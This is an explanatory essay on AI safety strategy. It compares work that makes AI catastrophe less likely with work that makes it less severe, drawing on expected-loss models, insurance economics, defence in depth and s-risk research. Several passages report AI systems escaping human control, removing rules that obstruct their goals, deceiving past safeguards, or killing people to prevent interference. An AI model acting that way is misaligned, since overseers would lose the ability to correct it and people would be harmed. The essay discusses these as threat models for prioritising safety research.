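# Making AI Failure Less Likely or Less Bad: How the Two Aims Compare, Conflict and Combine

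## What is the difference between making an AI failure less likely and making it less bad?

AI safety studies how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Most of its work on advanced systems is prevention, which is meant to make a catastrophe less likely. A much smaller line of work, softening, is meant to make the catastrophe less severe if prevention fails. The two can reduce expected harm equally. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an advanced AI system has a 10% chance of going catastrophically wrong, and that the catastrophe would do 100 units of harm. The expected harm is 10 units, and halving either the chance or the harm alone would reduce it to 5.

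| Expected loss | Catastrophe does 100 units of harm | Catastrophe does 50 units of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of catastrophe | 10 | 5 |
| 5% chance of catastrophe | 5 | 2.5 |

Each figure in the table is an expected loss, which is the probability of the bad event times its severity (L = p × S). Cutting either factor by some fraction cuts the expected loss by the same fraction, so each measure on its own reduces the loss from 10 to 5.

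Two measures can leave the same expected loss but different risks. The measure that halves the chance leaves a 95% probability that nothing happens and a 5% probability of losing the full 100 units. The measure that halves the harm leaves a 90% probability that nothing happens and a 10% probability of losing 50 units, so it rules out the 100-unit loss. Someone who mainly wants to avoid any disaster will prefer the first measure, while someone who mainly fears the worst case will prefer the second.

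Engineers of safety-critical systems try to make failures both less likely and less harmful. *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety*, a research post on a website about extreme suffering, gives an example of each. A backup power generator adds redundancy, which makes an outage less likely, while a fire suppression system limits the damage once a fire has started. The European Union's AI Act, in the text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with guidance from more than 100 experts, uses nearly the same words. It helps to consider the two factors separately because people tend to dismiss improbable events. As *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out, an event with low probability and very high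 severity can be just as worrying as a likely one.

In practice, researchers measure severity more crudely than likelihood. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts to spread their probabilities over five levels of harm for each of 24 AI risks. The top level, "catastrophic", began at, for example, a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, the experts put an average of 21.5% on that level within five years, assuming that nobody adds new safeguards. Because the level also includes human extinction, an intervention that reduced the harm from extinction to two million deaths would not change the score. Comparing efforts to make failures less bad with efforts to make them less likely therefore requires a scale that distinguishes between catastrophic outcomes. The scale also had no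 direct place for harm to animals or to AI systems. The survey told experts to adapt the column on human and civil rights to cover the welfare of AI systems, which they found hard to do.

### Failure, extinction and suffering

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims that its designers or users intend. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that advanced systems must keep doing so as they become more capable. An AI failure is an outcome in which an advanced AI system, or a group of them, escapes correction and shapes the future in ways its makers did not intend. This is close to what Bengio and colleagues call a loss of control scenario, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. Experts disagree widely about how likely such a scenario is. The previous edition of their report, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), found that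 some experts considered it implausible, some considered it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but took it seriously because it would be so severe.

Which measures count as prevention depends on how "failure" is defined. A device that stops an escaped AI from harming people counts as prevention if failure means human extinction, but as softening if failure means the escape, which has already happened. Under the definition above, it is softening.

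Extinction risk, the probability that humanity dies out, dominates public discussion of AI failure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects the usual evidence. Hundreds of prominent people signed a 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a survey from the same year, 38% of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25%. These figures estimate p, the probability of the outcome. They describe its severity only in phrases such as "extremely bad" or "catastrophic", and nobody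 asked the survey respondents how bad the outcome would be or whom it would affect.

The harm from an AI failure could go beyond human extinction, because an AI that has wiped out humanity may go on building things for a very long time, and some of those things may be able to suffer. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) defines an s-risk, or suffering risk, as a risk of severe suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has existed on Earth. Such a scale is possible because space is so large. The paper cites an estimate that a single star could support 10^25 minds, and if even a tiny fraction of that many minds lived in misery, their suffering would outweigh all the suffering in history. Philosophers disagree about whether digital minds could suffer at all, and much of the concern about s-risks from AI depends on the answer.

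Sotala and Gloor call s-risks comparable to extinction in both severity and probability. *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*, a later text from the same institute, the Center on Long-Term Risk, says that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction. Both statements can be true, since the worst cases are only part of the class, but the later one is more cautious. Neither is based on anything like a measured frequency.

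Much of the interest in s-risks comes from people with suffering-focused ethical views, which give special priority to reducing suffering. Some of these views hold that an act that adds suffering is acceptable if it also brings much more good, while others hold that no amount of good can make up for the most intense suffering. Sotala and Gloor trace such views to several ordinary intuitions, including that helping people who already exist matters more than creating new happy ones, and that happiness elsewhere cannot cancel out torture. People can hold either intuition without having a theory of ethics, and they can also reject both and still want to avoid s-risks.

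### Gloor's case for "fail-safe" measures

In *Suffering-focused AI safety* (2016), Lukas Gloor, a researcher at the Foundational Research Institute (now the Center on Long-Term Risk), argued for making AI failure less bad. Gloor uses "fail-safe" in a weak sense, for a measure that makes an AI cause less suffering if control over it fails than it would have caused otherwise, even if the world still ends.

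His argument starts from how much has to go right for a very good future. The right group must build the AI that gains a decisive lead over its competitors. That group must know how to give an AI good values, and must also have a satisfactory account of what those values are. It may also have to get decision theory (the theory of how an agent should choose) right while guarding against failures that are hard to foresee. Short of luck, all of this has to succeed. If, for illustration, each of the four steps had an independent 70% chance, the whole would succeed about 24% of the time. Avoiding the worst outcomes requires less, because it only means steering away from a subset of bad futures rather than reaching a particular good one.

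The argument works only if some bad outcomes are worse than others, because otherwise failure could not be made less bad. Gloor sorts bad outcomes into three kinds.

- **Controlled AI with bad goals.** The makers get exactly the system they wanted, and what they wanted is terrible. They might, for example, want to punish the members of some group they hate.
- **Near misses.** Careful makers get the goals almost right. The AI's goals might include a description of human-like beings and of conditions that are supposed to be good for them. Through a mistake the conditions are miserable, and the AI fills as much of the universe as it can with these beings.
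- **Uncontrolled AI.** The AI has goals that nobody intended and that probably have nothing to do with sentient beings. It causes suffering as a side effect. To estimate how common alien civilisations are, it might simulate the evolution of life many times over, in enough detail that the simulated creatures feel pain.

Controlled AI with bad goals is not a failure under the definition of AI failure given above, because the system does what its makers intend. This is one reason the Center on Long-Term Risk holds that solving alignment would not be enough to prevent s-risks. Gloor also treats this case separately. He proposes spreading better values and supporting the AI project with the best values, and he reserves the label "fail-safe" for work on near misses and uncontrolled AI. His suggestions for near misses include a simpler fallback goal that takes over if the main one turns out to be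 faulty.

Gloor argues that two AI systems can both escape control and kill everyone, yet leave very different amounts of suffering behind them. Consider an AI whose only aim is to make as many paperclips as possible. Any computer it runs for another purpose uses resources that could have become paperclips, so it has a reason to keep simulations and other side projects small. Now consider an AI whose only aim is to protect a single paperclip. Its goal takes up almost no resources, which leaves a galaxy's worth of matter for research, defence and precautions, and the suffering would occur in this supporting work. So the goal that sounds more modest could produce the worse future, though Gloor notes that the protector might be easier to bargain with. All this is reasoning about machines that nobody has built, and the ranking could well be wrong, but the broader point about differing amounts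 of suffering doesn't depend on it.

Many outcomes would avoid the worst, but that makes the task easier only if developers can steer an AI toward one of them. Gloor concedes that a project careless enough to produce an uncontrolled AI may not care about safety proposals either, and he expects making failures less bad to be easiest for near misses, where the researchers already know the dangers. *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety* also describes a technical obstacle to simply building in a rule against causing suffering: by default, an AI would have an incentive to remove any rule that gets in the way of its main goal. The post says that many, if not all, of its ideas may prove infeasible.

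If the worst outcomes are already much less likely than extinction, even an easy measure against them may reduce expected loss only slightly, unless they are bad enough to make up for their low probability. Gloor's argument from ease is therefore not enough to determine how valuable it is to make failure less bad. That also depends on how bad the worst outcomes are, and people with different values will estimate this differently.

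He expects those people to agree on fail-safe measures, which he calls "positive or at worst 'unobjectionable'" for virtually all other value systems. This is plausible. Someone who believes in rights will object to mass suffering because it violates the sufferers' rights. Even a classical utilitarian, who counts happiness and suffering on one scale and may accept a great deal of suffering in exchange for still more happiness, would rather have the happiness without the suffering. But people can easily accept a measure that requires nothing of them. We can infer little from their agreement about who would pay for the work, and they might disagree about any measure that made one outcome less bad by making another more likely.

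Gloor's institute first asked whether AI safety as a whole was good or bad for reducing suffering. By 2016 Gloor thought this question might matter less than it had seemed, because AI safety covers many kinds of work and someone choosing a project can pick the kinds that reduce suffering. The institute still chooses its work this way. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *About us* page, it now concentrates on harmful tendencies in AI systems and on failures of cooperation between them.

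### Complement, competition and conflict

The same advice applies to preventing AI failures and making them less bad. Each is a collection of measures, and a pair of measures can be related in any of three ways.

The two aims can complement each other. Few people want a future full of suffering, so an AI that does what people want should avoid creating one. Sotala and Gloor therefore put general alignment work first on their list of ways to reduce s-risks. In the table at the start, the two measures together reduce the expected loss to 2.5, which neither achieves alone.

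The two aims can also compete for money and people, even if work on one doesn't harm the other. A researcher who spends a year on fallback goals does not spend that year on alignment. The choice between them depends on which project reduces expected loss more for the same effort.

Conflict is the harder case, because a measure that improves one factor worsens the other. Suppose a prevention measure halves the chance of failure from 10% to 5%, but the remaining failures are three times as bad. The expected loss then rises by half. The standard worry is about near misses, since an AI that almost shares human values may do worse things to minds than an AI with no interest in them. Safety measures can also do harm by changing how people behave. *AI Safety: A Climb To Armageddon?* (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, 2024) describes how AI that seems safe could attract more funding and so bring a dangerous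 system sooner. A measure against extreme suffering might also raise the risk of extinction. Sotala and Gloor acknowledge that different value systems would then favour different choices, and they propose looking first for work that lowers one risk without raising the other.

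## How should a fixed budget be split between preventing failure and softening it?

A funder with a fixed budget, or a research group with a fixed staff, has to decide how much to devote to preventing failure and how much to softening it. In a simple model of this choice, the expected loss is the probability of failure multiplied by its severity, and spending can change both.

Let x be the amount spent on prevention and y the amount spent on softening. The probability of AI failure is p(x), and the severity of a failure, if one happens, is D(y). Both fall as spending rises. The expected loss is

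L = p(x) × D(y)

and the budget B fixes the total, so that x + y = B. The funder's problem is to choose x and y so that L is as small as possible. The model assumes that each unit of money affects only one factor. It therefore leaves out measures that do both jobs, and softening work that makes developers more reckless.

### The rule for the last unit

Suppose the funder moves a small sum from softening to prevention. The probability of failure falls by |p′(x)| for each unit moved, which lowers the expected loss by |p′(x)| × D(y). Severity rises by |D′(y)| per unit, which raises the expected loss by p(x) × |D′(y)|. If the funder splits the money between both aims and has found the best split, these two effects cancel, because otherwise moving money one way or the other would help. Dividing both by p(x) × D(y) gives

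|p′(x)| / p(x) = |D′(y)| / D(y)

Each side is now a percentage cut, so the last dollar spent on prevention should lower the probability of failure by the same percentage as the last dollar spent on softening lowers its severity. If another million dollars would cut the current probability by 2% or the current severity by 3%, it should go to softening.

These are percentages of the current level, not percentage points. Lowering the chance of failure from 40% to 39% removes one percentage point and reduces the expected loss by 2.5%. Lowering it from 2% to 1% also removes one point, but halves the expected loss.

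The rule does not depend on the starting levels of risk and harm. If AI failure were twice as likely as researchers had thought at every level of spending, p and p′ would both double and their ratio would stay the same. Optimists and pessimists about AI could therefore agree on how to split a safety budget even if they disagreed about its size.

Progress on either prevention or softening lowers the absolute value of work on the other. In the earlier example of a 100-unit catastrophe, halving the harm saves 5 units of expected loss when the chance is 10%, but only 2.5 once prevention has cut the chance to 5%. Halving the chance again would also save only 2.5, so successful prevention does not by itself make softening a worse use of money than further prevention. The case for softening gets stronger if that next halving costs more than the last one did, and weaker if it costs less.

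### Constant and diminishing returns

Suppose first that each unit spent on prevention cuts the remaining probability of failure by 5%, and each unit spent on softening cuts the remaining severity by 8%. With ten units, spending everything on prevention leaves 60% of the original expected loss, an even split leaves 51%, and spending everything on softening leaves 43%. Each unit multiplies the expected loss by either 0.95 or 0.92, so the loss is smallest when the whole budget goes to the side with the larger percentage cut per unit.

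Returns usually diminish, because people tend to do the easiest useful work first. Suppose that spending x on prevention makes the probability of failure, p, proportional to 1/(1 + x), and spending y on softening makes the damage from a failure, D, proportional to 1/(1 + y)^0.5, so softening is harder. A little more prevention then cuts p by a proportion of 1/(1 + x) per unit spent, and a little more softening cuts D by 0.5/(1 + y). The best split makes these rates equal, so 1 + x = 2(1 + y). With ten units to spend, x = 7 and y = 3.

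| Prevention | Softening | Probability left | Severity left | Expected loss left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 9.1% | 100% | 9.1% |
| 7 | 3 | 12.5% | 50% | 6.25% |
| 5 | 5 | 16.7% | 40.8% | 6.8% |
| 3 | 7 | 25% | 35.4% | 8.8% |
| 0 | 10 | 100% | 30.2% | 30.2% |

The best split leaves 1/16 (6.25%) of the original loss, while prevention alone leaves 1/11 (about 9.1%). Spending something on both matters more than getting the split exactly right. Moving one unit either way raises the loss only to about 6.4%, and even the reversed split of 3 and 7 does slightly better than prevention alone.

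The best split also depends on the size of the budget. On these curves, the first unit should go entirely to prevention, and the rest should be split two to one in favor of prevention.

What others have already spent matters in the same way. If they have put ten units into prevention and none into softening, one more unit of prevention lowers the probability of failure by about 8%, while a first unit of softening lowers its severity by 29%. A newcomer should then spend their first four and a half units on softening, even though softening is the harder task.

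### Self-protection and self-insurance

Economists have long studied the same two kinds of measure. In 1972 Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker named them self-protection, which lowers the probability of a loss, and self-insurance, which lowers its size. *Self-Insurance and Self-Protection as Public Goods* (Lohse, Robledo and Schmidt, 2010) illustrates the difference with burglary, where an alarm makes a break-in less likely and a safe limits what a burglar can take. In these terms, preventing AI failure is self-protection and softening it is self-insurance.

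More cautious people buy more self-insurance, and Lohse and colleagues show that this still holds when the measure is a public good, such as an emergency medical service. But Georges Dionne and Louis Eeckhoudt showed in 1985 that more cautious people don't always buy more self-protection. They pay for it whether or not the loss occurs, and it doesn't make the loss smaller, so a homeowner who buys an alarm and is burgled anyway ends up poorer than one who is burgled without having bought an alarm.

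*The economics of self-protection* (Peter, 2024) gives the example of someone with 200 who faces a 65% chance of losing 100 and can pay 30 to cut that chance to 35%. The average outcome is 135 and the variance is the same whether or not they pay. But paying lowers the worst outcome from 100 to 70, so people who are especially averse to downside risk will refuse, even though paying nearly halves the chance of the loss.

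Whether caution favours self-protection depends on how likely the loss is. In *Paying to Improve Your Chances*, McGuire, Pratt and Zeckhauser (1991) proved that more risk-averse people pay more to reduce the chance of a loss when that chance is below a switching point, where the payment resembles insurance, and less when it is above that point, where the payment resembles a gamble. The switching point depends on the people and the outcomes involved, so no single figure applies generally. Even for the simplest model, Peter (2025), in *The Self-Protection Problem*, calls clean predictions "notoriously difficult" to derive.

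Much of this difficulty goes away when the budget is fixed. The puzzle arises because paying for the alarm makes the bad outcome worse, but a funder dividing a set sum between prevention and softening will spend it either way. Risk aversion then favours softening, which shrinks the worst case. In the ten-unit example, suppose that a catastrophe twice as large counts as four times as bad. The funder should then minimise p × D² instead of p × D. Since D² is proportional to 1/(1 + y), it falls with spending on softening exactly as p falls with spending on prevention. The best split therefore moves from 7 units on prevention and 3 on softening to 5 on each.

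The choice is also harder when measures are unreliable. *Reliability of Risk Management* (Briys, Schlesinger and von der Schulenburg, 1991) found that the usual links between risk aversion and protective spending no longer hold when sprinklers may not work or insurers may go bankrupt. *Should We Do More When We Know Less?* (Li and Peter, 2018) compared prevention and softening directly. A preventive measure that will cut a 10% risk to either 2% or 8%, with even odds, is worth the same as one sure to cut it to 5%, because only the average probability matters to the buyer. A softening measure that will cut a loss of 100 to either 20 or 80, with even odds, is worth less to a risk-averse buyer than one sure to cut it to 50, because the buyer might be left with the loss of 80.

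Doubts about whether a measure will work therefore count against softening in a way they don't against prevention, at least for a risk-averse funder who must either accept the measure as offered or reject it. The result is less clear when the funder can choose how much to buy. Li and Peter find that the best amount of a measure can be higher or lower when its effect is uncertain than when it is certain, because a prudent buyer may buy extra to make up for the uncertainty.

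Most of this work treats the two tools separately. *National Adversity* (Ihori and McGuire, 2008) models a country that can use both. Its example is an island that floods every other year without dikes, and every eleventh year with dikes 15 feet tall. The island can also stockpile food. To have 100 pounds ready for each flood, it must save 100 pounds in every dry year without dikes, but only 10 with them. If one agency builds the dikes and another runs the stockpile, the first may overlook this benefit and build too little. In the version of the model where stockpiling has a constant and fair price, that agency builds no dikes.

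AI safety has the opposite imbalance, with most of the effort going to prevention, and nobody expects AI catastrophes to recur every eleven years. But the example does show that work on one factor can change the cost of work on the other, which the formula p(x) × D(y) leaves out. Two teams that each look only at their own results will miss this effect.

### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, apply similar reasoning to all threats to human survival. They describe three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience keeps some people alive and able to recover after a global catastrophe. Let c be the probability that a threat gets past prevention, g the probability that it then gets past response, and e the probability that it then gets past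 resilience. The extinction risk from that threat is

c × g × e

With invented values of 20%, 50% and 10%, the risk is 1%. Halving any of the three lowers it to 0.5%. Subtracting five percentage points from just one of them lowers the risk to 0.75% for prevention, 0.9% for response and 0.5% for resilience. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise comparing relative changes and asking which of the three probabilities the available money could halve the most times. This extends the rule of equal percentage cuts to three factors.

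A probability close to 100% is usually hard to halve. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, the damage will almost certainly be global, so they would spend little on response and put the money into deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies. Where each layer has a decent chance of stopping the threat, they recommend funding all three, because the cheap improvements in any one layer run out. They add that this holds only when the total budget is fairly large, which matches the ten-unit example, where the whole first unit goes to prevention.

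One test case is an AI system that improves unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them from interfering with its goals. Shelters and remote settlements might save some people from a pandemic, but an AI deliberately trying to reach everyone can anticipate such plans. If that puts e close to 100%, the reasoning about the asteroid applies to resilience, and the money should go to the two earlier layers.

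Response and resilience look like softening, since they act after something has gone wrong, but in the model their only benefit is to lower the chance that humanity dies out. A measure that spared the survivors of an AI failure decades of misery, or reduced the suffering in a world without humans, would have no value in the model. In terms of p(x) × D(y), the model covers the special case where severity has only two levels, extinction and everything else.

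### When the layers fail together

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore interactions between layers. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much these interactions can matter. Suppose that disaster requires ten safety techniques to all fail, and that each fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the probability of disaster is one in ten billion. If all ten fail in exactly the same circumstances, it is 10%, the same as with only one technique.

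The formula c × g × e allows for this, because g and e are probabilities given that the earlier layers have already failed. It would be a mistake to set g to the rate at which response fails against ordinary threats. An AI that has got past its developers' safeguards is probably more capable, or better at deception, than one that has not, and it may get past the next defence for the same reason.

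Dung and Mai checked seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. Three of the cheaper techniques train a model on human ratings, another AI's ratings, or a weaker supervisor's judgements. These share almost all their weaknesses, partly because they rely on the same standard way of training models. Dung and Mai conclude that a less reliable technique can be the better investment if it fails in different circumstances from the rest. They call their analysis exploratory, and it covers only techniques for making AI systems aligned in the first place.

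Softening has value only when prevention has failed. A fallback goal may well fail too if developers instil it with the same training that failed to instil the main goal.

The same problem arises when developers differ in how careful they are. Suppose a careful developer, with a 2% chance of failure, and a careless one, with an 18% chance, are equally likely to build the first very powerful AI. The overall chance of failure is 10%. Suppose also that a softening measure halves the severity of failure, but only the careful developer installs it. Averaged over the two developers, severity falls by 25%. But nine out of ten failures come from the careless developer, so the average severity of the failures that actually happen falls by only 5%. Gloor concedes that careless projects may ignore safety proposals, which could therefore greatly reduce the benefit of softening. They may ignore prevention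 proposals too, but prevention can still stop the careful developer's failures.

### What nobody knows about AI

To apply the rule, a funder would need to know by what percentage another million dollars would lower the probability of AI failure, and by what percentage it would lower the severity. Nobody knows either figure. Even a funder with a reliable estimate of the probability would not know how fast it falls with spending.

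The shape of the curves is just as uncertain. Diminishing returns are a reasonable guess for a mature field, but some safety research may be worth little until it is complete. A half-finished method for checking an AI's goals might not lower the risk at all. If each extra dollar does more than the last, splitting the budget can be worse than spending it all on prevention or all on softening failure.

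Many softening measures address only one kind of failure, which limits how much they can reduce overall severity. If near misses account for 4% of the expected harm from AI failure, halving the harm from near misses would lower D by 2%, and eliminating it would lower D by only 4%. The share due to near misses depends partly on facts about future AI systems and partly on ethics, including how to count futures worse than extinction.

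The recommended split is sensitive to these unknowns. In the ten-unit example, D was proportional to 1/(1 + y)^0.5, and softening received three units. If the exponent were 0.05 instead, the first unit of softening would lower severity by about 3%, while the tenth unit of prevention would still lower the probability by 9%. The best split would then give all ten units to prevention. On these curves, softening should receive part of the budget only if the exponent is above 1/11, and no data on AI show whether it is.

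## How does the split change when some futures are worse than extinction?

The formula p(x) × D(y) measures severity as the size of a loss and has no fixed zero point. A funder using the formula alone cannot distinguish an AI failure that leaves the universe empty from one that fills it with suffering. That requires a scale for the value of whole futures that includes negative values.

Forethought's *Supplement* (2025) contains a model that can be extended in this way. The philosopher William MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell wrote it to accompany a series of essays on improving the long-run future.

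### Surviving times Flourishing

In this model, value means the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the value of the universe. The extinction of all life from Earth scores 0. The best feasible future, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, scores 1. The expected value of the future then has two parts:

V = S × (value given survival) + (1 − S) × (value given no survival)

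S, or Surviving, is the probability that nothing happens this century to all but guarantee a future of near-zero value. "Near zero" means within 0.1 percentage points of it. An AI takeover that leaves people alive in a nearly worthless future therefore counts as a failure to survive. Because the second part is about zero by definition, MacAskill and Trammell drop it, which leaves

V ≈ S × F

where F, or Flourishing, is the expected value of the future if humanity survives. They also assume that nobody today can change the odds of survival in later centuries.

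Their illustrative figures are 80% for S and 10% for F. One more percentage point of F adds 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 to the value of the future, while one more point of S adds 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, so the point of F is worth 8 times as much. Forethought prefers to compare equal proportional cuts in each shortfall. Cutting the 90-point shortfall in F by 1% adds 0.0072, and cutting the 20% risk of catastrophe by 1% adds 0.0002, a ratio of 36. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) reaches the same ratio by imagining complete solutions. Removing all risk of catastrophe would gain 2% of the value of the best feasible future, and making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 72%.

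These ratios depend heavily on the inputs. The second ratio is only 1.9 when S is 65% and F is 50%, but 9,801 when S is 99% and F is 1%. The first ratio is S divided by F, so someone who accepts 10% for F but also puts the chance of survival at 10% would value a percentage point of each equally. The ratios also measure what is at stake, not what a given sum of money can achieve. Forethought guesses that work on Flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on Surviving, but also 10 to 100 times less tractable.

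Preventing a catastrophe may also be worth less than it seems, because the worlds that need rescuing may tend to be badly run. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. The averages are 10% and 20%, as before. Now suppose someone learns that they have prevented a catastrophe. Catastrophes are 19 times as likely in the badly run world, so the probability of being in that world rises to 95%. The expected value of F falls from 10% to 1.9%, and the rescue is worth about a fifth of what it seemed. Forethought acknowledges that the correlation could run the other way. If computers can do far more with the same hardware than anyone has managed so far, AI takeover is more likely, but a surviving civilisation could also achieve more.

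### Restoring the missing term

The model assumes that failure is worth about zero and that F is positive. Forethought concedes that on many views an AI takeover is very unlikely to be worth exactly zero, which is why it uses the looser "near zero". But a future worth −0.5 isn't near zero either, so under the definition it counts as surviving, even if every human is dead, and it lowers F. MacAskill accordingly places s-risks under Flourishing.

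That classification is awkward for anyone comparing prevention with softening, because it averages the aftermath of an AI takeover together with the future of human civilisation. The two can be separated by changing what the letters stand for. Let S be the probability of avoiding AI failure, F the value of the future if humanity avoids it, and B the value of the future after a failure. Then

V = S·F + (1 − S)·B

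A small increase in S moves probability from the failed future to the successful one, so it raises expected value by F − B per unit. An increase in B helps only if failure happens, so it raises expected value by 1 − S per unit. The table keeps S at 0.8 and F at 0.1 and compares an empty future after failure with a terrible one. The terrible future's value of −0.5 is illustrative, not anyone's estimate.

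| | B = 0 | B = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of the future | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| Gain from one more percentage point of S | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| Gain from one more percentage point of B | 0.002 | 0.002 |

Making the failed future worse multiplies the value of prevention by six but doesn't change the value of each point of B. So the possibility of terrible futures is, first of all, an argument for preventing AI failure.

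Futures worse than extinction strengthen the case for softening in a different way, because they contain suffering that it can reduce. If failure leaves an empty universe, a measure that removes suffering has nothing to remove. If failure has a value B of −0.5, raising B to −0.45 gains 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, which is more than the gain from making failure one percentage point less likely. Removing all the suffering, so that every failure left an empty universe, would gain 0.1, almost as much as the 0.12 from preventing every failure.

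The equation can also be written as

V = F − (1 − S) × (F − B)

The last term is the expected loss from earlier, with 1 − S as the probability of failure and F − B as its severity, so equal percentage cuts to either still do equal good. Raising B from −0.5 to −0.45 lowers severity from 0.6 to 0.55, about 8%. A prevention measure would have to cut the chance of failure by the same 8%, from 20% to about 18.3%, to do as much good.

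The lesson about badly run worlds also loses much of its force when B is very low. If a rescue reveals that F is 1.9% instead of 10%, the gain from the rescue falls by about four fifths when the alternative was an empty universe. When the alternative was a future worth −0.5, the gain falls only from 0.6 to 0.519, or by about 14%. (This takes B to be the same in both worlds. A badly run world might also have worse failures, which would make the rescue more valuable.)

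B can rise above zero. In the table, a point of B is worth two points of S even when a failed future has no value, because making that future slightly good is as useful as making a bad one less bad. Forethought would like developers to choose an AI's goals so that it would still produce a good future even if it escaped control and disempowered humanity. It counts this among the most neglected kinds of work, since hardly anyone has a personal interest in what a misaligned AI does after killing everyone.

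B can also be negative without any suffering. Forethought estimates a roughly even chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe if no intelligent life from Earth did. If they would, an AI that spread worthless structures through space would take resources that the aliens might have used well. To keep such cases from dominating the comparison, MacAskill and Trammell suggest moving the zero point to a takeover by AIs that spread, feel nothing and pursue a worthless goal.

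### When prevention does harm

In the extended model, preventing AI failure does harm when F is below B, that is, when the future under human control would be worse than the future after a failure. The sign of V doesn't affect this. In the right-hand column of the table, the future as a whole has negative expected value, but prevention is worth six times as much as in the left-hand column.

If extinction leaves nothing behind, preventing it does harm whenever F is negative. But preventing an AI failure can still be good when F is negative, as long as the AI would have created something even worse.

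Some people take seriously the possibility that F is below B. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2014) left open whether controlled or uncontrolled AI would create more suffering. He expected that an AI that seized control of Earth would colonise the galaxy without necessarily caring about the suffering of weaker creatures. But humans with powerful AI could colonise it too. He still thought AI safety was a very important field for altruists, with many ways to benefit everyone.

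The blog post *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* lists ways a human future could have negative value. People might spread suffering wildlife to other planets, deny digital minds any moral consideration, or punish wrongdoers excessively. The post criticizes another model in MacAskill's series, which treats the value of a future as the product of many factors, each between zero and one. Because such a product can never be negative, the post calls the model "a major mistake" and warns that efforts to increase humanity's power could do harm. The same objection applies to the assumption that F is positive. MacAskill says that people should take s-risks seriously and that some may reasonably make them their top priority, but his series is mostly about making good futures better.

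*The moral blind spot in AI governance* gives a further reason to expect a low F. Aligning powerful AI with society's present values could make the moral failings in those values permanent. This does not by itself put F below B, because an AI that escaped control might have absorbed the same values, a risk the paper also discusses. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds that alignment does not appear to be necessary for avoiding s-risks. But F would be below B only if failures typically produced misaligned AIs that cause little suffering, or if human futures were very bad.

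A more sceptical position is that nobody can know the sign of F. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) points out that well-known calculations of the value of preventing extinction assume that people will have good lives for between 100 million and 10 billion years. Yet in Philip Tetlock's research on political and economic experts, the accuracy of forecasts declined toward chance about five years out. The paper argues that if people are completely ignorant about the far future, they should consider a good one and a bad one equally likely, so the far future has an expected value of zero. Preventing extinction is then worth roughly the lives of the people extinction would have killed, and some global health charities do more good for the money.

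Complete ignorance is a strong assumption, and the paper treats it only as plausible. The choice between prevention and softening also depends on F − B, and people can sometimes compare two futures without knowing what either is worth. For example, a future run by beings who care somewhat about suffering seems likely to contain less of it than an equally large future run by an AI that doesn't care. Someone who thinks even that comparison is impossible has no long-term reason to prefer prevention to doing nothing, and would probably also doubt that anyone can tell which measures raise B.

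### Giving suffering more weight

Each future contains some good and some bad, and people disagree about how much weight the bad should get. MacAskill personally estimates, allowing for uncertainty about ethics, that a bad such as suffering should count about 4 to 10 times as much as an equal amount of a good such as happiness. If w is the weight given to bads, the value of a future is its goods minus w times its bads.

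Suppose, with invented figures, that a future without AI failure contains 0.12 of good and 0.02 of bad, and that a future after failure contains no good and 0.05 of bad. The chance of failure is again 20%.

| Weight on suffering (w) | F | B | Gain from one more point of S | Gain from halving the suffering after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.0015 | 0.005 |
| 4 | 0.04 | −0.20 | 0.0024 | 0.020 |
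| 10 | −0.08 | −0.50 | 0.0042 | 0.050 |

Both kinds of work become more valuable as the weight w rises, but softening gains more. Halving the suffering after failure cuts severity by about 17% when w is 1 and by about 60% when w is 10. Under the rule of equal percentage cuts, a funder who uses the heavier weight should be willing to pay much more for the same softening measure. In the last row F is negative, so by that standard an empty universe would be better than the human future. Preventing AI failure is still worthwhile, because the AI's future is worse than either.

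The result changes if failure leaves less suffering than success. Suppose the amount of suffering in the failed future is only 0.01. The value of prevention then falls as w, the weight on suffering, rises. It reaches zero when w is 12 and is negative above that. With a heavy weight on suffering, whether prevention is good therefore depends on which future contains more suffering. Views on which no amount of happiness can make up for suffering in effect give suffering unlimited weight, so on those views that comparison alone decides whether prevention is good.

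MacAskill's own weight does not lead him to favour work on s-risks. He expects people to miss opportunities for good more often than they create great evils, and he notes that many people who worked on s-risks have concluded they are "clueless" about how to reduce them. He suspects work on better futures is generally the higher priority, but says he is far from certain.

### How likely are the worst futures?

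B is an average over every kind of AI failure, so it depends on both how often failures produce terrible futures and how terrible those futures are. All published probabilities for s-risks are personal judgements, and they often concern different events. A happy civilisation on thousands of planets could contain more suffering than Earth ever has, and so count as an s-risk by the usual definition, but still score well above zero.

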